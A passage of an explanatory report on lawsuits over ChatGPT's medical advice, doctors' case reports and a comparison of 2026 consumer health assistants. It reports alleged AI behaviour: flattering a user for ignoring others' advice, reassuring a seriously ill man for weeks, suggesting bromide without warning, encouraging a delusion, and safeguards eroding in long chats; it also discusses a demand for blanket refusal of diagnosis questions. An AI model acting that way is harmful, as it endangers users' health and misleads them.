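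The argument about other causes has some force in each of these cases. Winters had an emergency crew, a wife who is a nurse and a congregation that urged him to go to hospital. Nelson had been drinking. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Times that isolating a single cause is impossible in most of the suits against OpenAI. But the law doesn't require a single cause. In California, the defendant's conduct usually only has to be a substantial factor in the harm. Winters can also argue that ChatGPT weakened the other influences on him, since it praised him for ignoring his church and questioned his wife's advice.

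The terms of use are a weaker defence for a health product than for a general one. According to the Winters complaint, OpenAI changed its policies in October 2025 to forbid using ChatGPT for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Less than three months later, the company announced a feature that explains users' own test results. A jury might doubt that customers could use the feature as advertised and still follow the policy.

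Retiring GPT-4o does not settle the claims for damages, which concern alleged past harm. It matters more for the court orders the plaintiffs want about OpenAI's future conduct. A judge has little reason to order the destruction of a model that ChatGPT no longer offers, unless OpenAI might bring it back.

Whether a court treats ChatGPT as speech or as a product could decide several claims at once. Alexandra Lahav, a law professor at Cornell, told the Times that the cases are on the border between the two. Someone injured by a shattering blender can sue its maker, but someone who follows bad advice in a book usually can't sue the publisher for a defective product. Goldman thinks ChatGPT's answers deserve constitutional protection because people at OpenAI choose how it responds, much as publishers make choices about books. That comparison fits a general essay on dizziness better than a series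 of replies about one man's symptoms and circumstances.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected a First Amendment defence in a suit over the chatbot service Character.AI, according to ArentFox Schiff. The ruling came early in the case, which was later settled. It does not bind California's courts, but it shows that such a suit can survive a first challenge.

### No ruling yet on the medical claims

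As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for medical advice. In February, a San Francisco judge agreed to group 12 suits against the company, most of them over psychological harm, under one judge. OpenAI supported this, while the Raine family and one other plaintiff opposed it. The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused all 12 suits until the courts assigned that judge, so OpenAI could not pursue its arguments for dismissing the claims in the meantime.

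ArentFox Schiff reports that the Winters suit has since joined this group. Grouping the cases saves work and avoids contradictory rulings, but it can delay any decision on medical advice, which raises different questions from delusions or self-harm.

### The requests to halt ChatGPT Health

Winters asks the court to pause OpenAI's consumer health products, including ChatGPT Health, until independent auditors have found them safe. He also wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help, and to refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment. Nelson's parents request a similar pause and want ChatGPT to always refuse questions about illegal drugs.

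OpenAI released the July version the day after Winters sued, and it was still available in December. The complaint asks for a pause as one of the remedies if Winters wins the case, which could take years. To get one sooner, his lawyers would have to persuade a judge that he is likely to win and that the danger is too urgent to wait for a trial.

In another case, in April, a woman said that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her, and a California judge issued an emergency order requiring OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). That order protected one person from one identified user. Before switching off a product across the whole country, a judge would also have to consider the people it helps.

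The request for a pause depends mostly on the claim under unfair competition law, which lets a court issue orders that protect the public. To sue under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property through the unfair practice. Winters may qualify because he bought a ChatGPT subscription in June 2025. OpenAI can reply that he paid for GPT-4o and never used the product he wants paused.

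The complaint also doesn't define "safe". If it means that ChatGPT never misses an emergency, no chatbot or doctor would pass. An audit would need a limit, such as the share of emergencies in which the chatbot may advise waiting, and a rule for what happens when OpenAI changes the model a few weeks later. The demand that ChatGPT refuse all questions about diagnosis would also prevent good answers, such as the one that sent Bethany Crystal to an emergency room with a dangerous blood disorder.

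The plaintiffs still have a strategic reason to ask. Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, told Nelson's parents that publicity about his death had not changed OpenAI's behaviour but that a lawsuit might. After her earlier litigation against Character.AI, the company changed its safety practices and barred children from using its chatbots.

### Why suits over GPT-4o mention ChatGPT Health

The Winters complaint's most direct link to ChatGPT Health is its claim that the product uses GPT-4o's "foundational architecture". The evidence for this is poor, since the January and July versions both launched with later models. Those models may share some underlying technology with GPT-4o, as most of OpenAI's models probably do, but that doesn't show that they make the same mistakes.

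Both suits also cite the Mount Sinai finding that the January version missed about half of emergencies, a figure based on two illnesses. The Winters complaint further overstates the study by claiming that ChatGPT Health becomes less reliable at sending people to the emergency room as their condition gets worse. The researchers said something similar only about the suicide crisis banner. The lawyers also write that a newer model did not reach a 70% "success rate" in realistic conversations. This figure is probably a HealthBench score, which does not measure the share of patients who get safe advice.

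The plaintiffs' argument about OpenAI's behaviour is more persuasive. Jain says that the company released GPT-4o knowing that people used it for medical triage, without enough testing or openness about the risks. Tech Justice Law adds, in its press release on the Nelson suit, that nothing in OpenAI's business practices has changed. OpenAI has published much more about its health tests than it did in 2024, so "nothing" is too strong. But it has not published results from testing the July version with linked records, or a rate of missed emergencies together with the cases used to calculate it.

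Several features the lawyers blame also exist in the July version. Winters had uploaded X-rays and lab results to ordinary ChatGPT, and Health makes it easier to share such records. The chatbot's memory of his Bible study shaped its replies about his symptoms, and in the July version memories can still pass between health conversations and other chats. Newer models may handle those memories more sensibly, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since GPT-4o. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested the newer models and safeguards over weeks of health conversations with one user.

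Linked data might also have helped Winters. A watch could have recorded weeks with almost no steps and perhaps a fast heartbeat, which is common with clots in the lungs. His hospital record would have contained no diagnosis of dysautonomia. A good model could have used both facts to reassess its earlier explanation, but a poor one could have taken the low step count as proof that he was resting properly.

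### How harm can build up over a long chat

Most tests of medical chatbots score a single reply, but the failures in these suits developed over weeks or months, and the individual messages often look less alarming than the full exchange. For example, telling a dizzy man to take it easy is ordinary advice on the first day, especially after an emergency crew has examined him, but it becomes dangerous when he has spent a month in a recliner.

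An early guess can also become an assumption. After ChatGPT attributed Winters's spells to dysautonomia, it interpreted each new one as part of his recovery from that condition. A doctor can make the same mistake, but a patient can get a fresh look by seeing another doctor. Winters kept returning to ChatGPT, which could draw on his earlier chats and its own earlier conclusions. In the July version, users can update their list of conditions by telling ChatGPT about them, so a chatbot's guess could conceivably end up on that list if the user came to believe it.

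Warnings can also drop out of a long conversation, because a language model can take only a limited amount of text into account when it writes a reply. The Nelson complaint alleges that OpenAI kept this limit tight in GPT-4o, so that earlier refusals were lost while his drug use came to look normal. The allegation is hard to confirm without OpenAI's technical records, but the company has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, according to ArentFox Schiff.

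Based on these accounts, researchers could test whether a long conversation history keeps a chatbot from recognising danger. They could give it 30 days of messages from an invented patient whose symptoms slowly worsen, and record the day on which it first insists that the patient see a doctor. They could then send the final day's symptoms in a new conversation and compare the answers. If the chatbot recognised the danger only in the new conversation, the long history would be the likely reason.

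### Case reports from doctors

Doctors have also published accounts of patients who were harmed after using a chatbot. The best known is *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk. After consulting ChatGPT, a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide was once a common sedative, but it builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks there before he recovered.

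The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older model, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have received a correct answer about chemistry and applied it to his diet. A follow-up question about how he planned to use the bromide could have prevented the poisoning.

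His blood test could also have misled a chatbot with linked records. Some laboratory machines count bromide as chloride, so his results appeared to show too much chloride. A chatbot that treated the reading as accurate might have encouraged him to cut out even more salt.

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (2024) describes a case more like Winters's. A man who had double vision after a heart procedure asked ChatGPT about it, found the answer reassuring and put off going to hospital. He had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can be a warning sign of a stroke.

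*"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which encouraged the idea. She had also slept very little and was taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. The doctors had her full chat logs, unlike those in the bromide case, but still could not determine how much the chatbot had contributed to her delusion.

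Case reports have an advantage over lawsuits because the clinicians who write them examined the patient and are not seeking damages. But journals favour unusual cases, and bromide poisoning is now so rare that this case attracted attention for that reason alone.

### Why these cases give no rate

More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so many of them will fall seriously ill soon afterwards by coincidence. In rich countries, very roughly 1 adult in 1,000 has a clot in the lungs each year. At that rate, a group of 300 million would have nearly 6,000 such clots a week even if ChatGPT influenced no one's decisions. The timing of Winters's clot, after he used ChatGPT, is therefore weak evidence against it. The important evidence is the content of the messages and what he did after reading them.

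Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the number of lawsuits either. The Star put the total at more than two dozen by May, but that includes suits against all chatbot makers and for all kinds of harm. Most people who get bad advice recover, never learn that it was bad, or never speak to a lawyer. Families may not be able to open a dead relative's account. Lawsuits also leave out the people whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor in time.

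Complaints also quote the messages that help the plaintiff. In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, which was not obvious from the messages his family quoted. Those referrals do not excuse the other messages, but they show why a judge needs the whole conversation. For Winters, the full record would show how often ChatGPT advised him to see a doctor during those five weeks and whether he had told it about the emergency crew's reassurance.

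## Rival health assistants in 2026

If a court halted ChatGPT Health, Americans could still link their medical records to an assistant from Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic or Google. All four companies made these assistants available to US customers in the first five months of 2026, and Apple began testing a health chatbot in November.

The table gives the terms, mostly as the companies describe them. HealthEx, which appears twice, fetches records from hospitals and clinics at the patient's request, as b.well did for the January version of ChatGPT Health.

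| Product | US launch in 2026 | Price | Records and devices | Training and ads | Reaching a clinician | Published safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (OpenAI) | 7 January for testers, 23 July for adults generally | Free | Hospital portals, One Medical, Function Health, Apple Health, Health Connect | Neither with synced data; training on chats depends on the user's setting | Advises seeing one | Scores on written questions, none with linked records |
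| Claude (Anthropic) | 11 January, in beta | Pro or Max subscription | HealthEx, Function Health, Apple Health, Health Connect | No training on health data; launch post doesn't cover ads | Advises seeing one | Scores on medical calculations and simulated clinical tasks |
| Health AI (Amazon) | January for One Medical members, March for other customers in stages | Free; $29 per online visit, up to five free with Prime | Health information exchanges, One Medical, health purchases on Amazon | Trains on patterns without direct identifiers; Amazon Ads can't use clinic or pharmacy data | Message, video or in person | Describes its tests but gives no results |
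| Copilot Health (Microsoft) | 12 March waiting list, later a preview | Microsoft 365 subscription | HealthEx, Function Health, over 50 wearables | Neither | Searches for doctors | None found for the product |
| Google Health Coach | 19 May | $9.99 a month or $99 a year | US medical records, Fitbit, Pixel Watch, Apple Health, Health Connect | No Google Ads use of Fitbit health data; launch posts don't cover training | Advises seeing one | Studies of other Google health chatbots |
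| Apple Health AI Usage Study | 15 November | Open to study volunteers | Apple Health data, including lab results | No training; announcement doesn't cover ads | May suggest seeing one | Study under way |

Of the three general chatbots, only ChatGPT lets people on a free plan link their records, which matters because many people with no doctor to ask are also short of money. Anthropic limits this to Pro and Max subscribers. Copilot Health is a preview for adults who pay for a personal Microsoft 365 plan, according to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*.

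### Assistants inside a general chatbot

Microsoft keeps Copilot Health in a separate space, an approach OpenAI gave up in July. It doesn't share conversations there with ordinary Copilot. New users can let Copilot Health search their earlier Copilot chats once for health information, then choose what to add to a health profile. OpenAI found that people often kept asking about health outside its separate space, and Copilot users may well do the same. If so, many of their questions would be answered without the linked data or the extra privacy.

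Copilot Health keeps conversations for 18 months by default but doesn't store the linked records. It reads them as needed to answer questions or produce the "insights" on the user's home page. Disconnecting a hospital therefore ends Copilot Health's access to that hospital's records, although old conversations may still contain parts of them.

Claude uses a connector, an add-on that lets it request data from another company's system. Anthropic's *HealthEx* lists separate tools for fetching medicines, lab results, vital signs, allergies and other parts of the record. According to HIT Consultant (2026), users first verify their identity with biometrics and a government ID, and Claude then retrieves only what a question needs, such as one lab trend.

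That could help with accuracy, since full notes led to more timing errors than a short summary in Google's experiment with patient records. It could also cause Claude to miss something. If it fetched the 61-year-old woman's blood tests but not her medicines, it could not connect her raised creatinine with the lisinopril, even if the drug was in her record.

Users of all three chatbots have to arrange any care themselves. Copilot Health offers the most help with this, letting users search for US clinicians by specialty, location, language and insurance.

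### An assistant attached to a clinic

Amazon owns One Medical, so its assistant, Health AI, can pass a patient to a clinician who works for the same company. If a woman has burning pain when urinating, for example, ChatGPT can explain that she may have a urinary infection and tell her to contact a clinic. Health AI can open a message consultation with a One Medical clinician, who can prescribe an antibiotic, if appropriate, for her to collect from Amazon Pharmacy or another pharmacy.

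Amazon's introductory offer gives Prime members up to five free message consultations for more than 30 conditions, including urinary infections. Anyone else can pay $29. If a patient with a urinary infection also has a fever and pain in her side, the infection might have reached her kidneys, and she could need an examination that can't be done by message. One Medical can arrange an appointment, but only if it has a clinic nearby, and Amazon would have to send emergencies elsewhere.

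The patient chooses whether the clinician receives a summary of the chat. Andrew Diamond, One Medical's chief medical officer, explains in Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website, expands free virtual care* that some people tell the AI things they would not tell their doctor. The choice protects their privacy, but a patient who withholds the summary may also withhold the detail that led the chatbot to recommend a visit.

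Amazon has financial incentives both for and against advising more people to see a clinician. This advice brings One Medical paid visits and new members, but each free consultation costs Amazon money. Diamond also says that many people's needs can be met without a physician. He gives no figures for how often Health AI advises people to see a clinician or how often that advice is right.

Amazon Health Services is subject to HIPAA, unlike OpenAI or Microsoft's Copilot Health, so its patients have legal protection that does not depend on a company's promises. But HIPAA doesn't stop Amazon from training Health AI on what it learns from them. The company uses "abstracted patterns", for instance from many patients' questions about drug interactions, with names removed. Microsoft promises not to train on Copilot Health data at all, but if it changed that policy, users would have to rely on the same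 consumer-protection laws that cover OpenAI.

### Assistants built on a watch or phone

In May, Google renamed its Fitbit tracker app Google Health and released a paid coach built on its Gemini models. The coach plans workouts, comments on sleep and summarises medical records, and it can detect a change before the user thinks to ask about it.

A runner's resting heart rate might climb from 58 to 70 over two weeks. Their tracker would record the rise even if they felt only a little tired. A fitness coach could suggest easier training, which would be sensible after a hard month, but the cause could also be an infection or an overactive thyroid. A coach that attributes every reading to training might delay a diagnosis. Asking about fever, weight loss and new medicines before changing the plan would help.

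Google states in the small print of *A new era for your wellness* (Helgren, 2026) that the coach is not intended for medical purposes and that Google Health does not use records to diagnose or monitor disease. It advises users to consult a professional before making changes that affect their health. Google plans to let users share their data with a doctor, which would make that advice easier to follow.

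Apple has put its chatbot in a research study instead of in its Health app. The study will accept up to 200,000 US adults aged 21 or over who own an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model that runs Apple's AI features. Participants can ask health questions, share some of their Apple Health data and rate the answers. Apple will examine whether they trust and understand the answers, and what they then do about their health. The study app may suggest contacting a healthcare provider if it detects a worrying question.

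The answers in Apple's health chatbot come from OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians that missed fewer of Mount Sinai's emergency cases than the January version of ChatGPT Health did. Apple's software then simplifies the language, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), and the app links to the medical papers behind each answer. Simplifying could make a warning clearer or remove an important condition, so testing both the original answer and the final wording would be useful.

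In Apple's announcement, Robert Wachter welcomes the prospect of patients and doctors using versions of the same tools. They would spend less time arguing about sources. But a doctor who checks the patient's answer with OpenEvidence gets a less independent second opinion, because a mistake in the tool could affect both answers.

Apple's study could measure what people do after using a chatbot, which few researchers have tracked. But volunteers with recent iPhones are probably richer and more comfortable with technology than most patients. Apple also mentions no control group in its announcement, and without one it will struggle to show that its chatbot improved anyone's decisions.

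### Microsoft's study of difficult diagnoses

Microsoft's strongest medical result comes from a different system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, in which MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis.

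On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%, although the physicians could use reference materials. Few generalists would expect to solve such cases without a specialist. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. That result is more relevant to everyday medicine, and it is strong evidence that AI can now work through a diagnosis better than many doctors when both have the same simulated patient.

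In a simulation, answers come from a case file and test results arrive as soon as someone orders the test. At home, a person may misunderstand the chatbot's questions, and the chatbot can't order a scan. The person also needs more than a correct diagnosis. Doctors found Scott Winters's blood clots once he reached hospital, but he had gone five weeks without being advised to go there.

The study therefore measures a skill useful in a health assistant, but it cannot show how often such an assistant reassures someone who is seriously ill or alarms someone who is well. A trial like Oxford's, with people using Copilot Health, would come closer to showing this.

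It is also unclear whether Copilot Health uses any of this technology. In *Introducing Copilot Health*, Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) described MAI-DxO as a research system and promised to add features based on it only after "rigorous clinical evaluations" and with clear labels. Microsoft's help page for Copilot Health does not mention MAI-DxO, so customers have no reason to expect the 83% to apply to its answers.

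### What the companies stand to gain

Microsoft's consumer products already receive more than 50 million health questions a day, and Google Search receives over a billion, according to Google's *A new era for your health and wellness* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called health "the most important application of AI, full stop" in an interview for Axios' *Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool* (2026).

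Linked records give people a reason to stay with one assistant, and EMARKETER describes health as a chance for AI companies to build a "sticky" habit. A patient who has connected three hospitals and corrected a list of medicines will not want to repeat the work elsewhere. Microsoft can use that reluctance to keep Microsoft 365 subscribers, and Anthropic can use it to sell Claude plans. OpenAI charges nothing for Health, but it gains frequent users. Since November, it has also gained conversations about real records, and it may train on those conversations if users' settings allow.

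Google also sells a $99 tracker, the Fitbit Air, which comes with three months of the coach. After that, a subscription costs $99 a year. Google includes the coach in its more expensive AI plans as well.

Amazon has the most ways to earn money from a single conversation. TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Health AI to Its Retail App* describes the assistant as a way to bundle Prime, One Medical and the pharmacy. The assistant can also recommend products from Amazon's shop. Amazon says it does so when customers ask, but PPC Land reports that recommendations appear when they are "contextually appropriate". If PPC Land is right, someone who asks why they sleep badly could be offered a supplement.

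Amazon promises not to use One Medical or pharmacy data to market "general merchandise" in its shop. This wording seems to allow Amazon to use the data to market health products, though the company does not say that it does.

Anthropic's larger health business may be outside the consumer market. Fortune (2026) noted at the January launch that the company had focused less on consumers than OpenAI. Anthropic launched the record links alongside tools for hospitals and insurers, which can use Claude to review requests for treatment or appeal denied claims.

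### What the records partners gain or risk

Federal rules on patient access limit Epic's ability to keep ChatGPT out. Hospitals may like software that works smoothly with popular chatbots, but patients who read their results in ChatGPT have less reason to open MyChart, Epic's portal, and may blame the hospital when a record arrives incomplete.

b.well had the advantage of carrying records for the best-known chatbot. The danger for a company in that position is that its customer can replace it, and OpenAI bought Torch soon after announcing the January version. Microsoft and Anthropic both chose HealthEx, whose network covers more than 50,000 US provider organisations. That gives HealthEx two large customers, but a breach or an outage there could affect people on both assistants.

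Patients of Amazon's One Medical can link their records to ChatGPT, even though Amazon offers them a competing assistant, Health AI. The link is convenient for patients and may make the clinics more attractive, but Amazon would rather they used Health AI, which can direct them to a One Medical appointment.

Function Health, which sells large panels of blood tests, connects to ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot Health. Clear explanations of the results make the panels easier to sell. The panels also produce false alarms, and a chatbot that exaggerates them could frighten customers into buying more tests, which would be good for Function's profits but bad for the customers. If the chatbot explains the false alarms well, some customers might question whether they needed so many tests.

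Hospitals and clinics risk losing influence over where patients go. Arielle Trzcinski, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fierce Healthcare that providers who are slow to offer similar tools will fall behind. In Forrester's data, 28% of consumers would trust a public AI tool for initial guidance on symptoms, about the same as the 26% who would trust one from their healthcare provider.

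### Whether competition has shortened testing

Trzcinski calls the market "a first-to-market race", and the dates fit. Anthropic announced its links to health records four days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Amazon and Microsoft made their announcements in the same week in March. A company that expects customers to stay with the first assistant they set up has a reason to launch before its tests are complete.

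At the July launch, Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician who helps lead OpenAI's physician network, told reporters that the company was "now" evaluating answers that use linked records, according to Fierce Healthcare. This may mean that the work was at an early stage when the product opened to the public. But she may also have been describing tests that OpenAI had already finished, since the company says physicians tested the product extensively before release.

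Most of these products spent months with smaller groups before their general release, which suggests that the companies did not rush. Some One Medical members began testing Amazon's assistant in early 2025, about a year before its January launch. Google's coach was in public preview from October 2025 until May, and OpenAI took more than six months to move from its first testers to a general release. Apple chose to begin with a study, which shows that a large company can still move slowly, but the choice leaves Apple without a general product to compete with the others.

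Companies use trial periods to fix bugs, add hospitals or see which features people like, as well as to check safety, so a long trial is not necessarily a careful one. Amazon gives the most detail about its safety checks. Before launch, its clinicians assessed the assistant on invented conversations, including emergencies, and required it to do at least as well as clinicians on safety-critical decisions. Other AI agents now review the assistant's conversations as they happen and pass some to human clinicians.

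That arrangement is sensible, but Amazon has not published the pass mark, the number of failures or the share of dangerous answers that the reviewing agents catch. Diamond calls the performance "really extraordinary", but outsiders can't judge that without the results. The agents may also share the weaknesses of the assistant they review.

The other companies' evidence has similar gaps. In its launch post, Anthropic cites tests of medical calculations and simulated clinical tasks, neither of which shows what a patient would do after reading a reply. Microsoft has a panel of more than 230 physicians and an outside certificate for how it manages AI, but the certificate does not measure the accuracy of its answers. Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026) reports a 15% improvement in the accuracy of sleep stages, but that figure applies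 to the tracker's readings, not the coach's advice.

None of this proves that a company cut its tests short to beat a rival. The closest thing to direct evidence is the allegation in the Nelson lawsuit that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's testing to launch before Google. That allegation concerns an older general model, and no court has tested it. Settling the question for health assistants would require the companies' original test plans and a record of what they had finished by launch day. Competition could also improve safety if companies published comparable rates of missed emergencies, because customers could then choose the assistant that missed the fewest.
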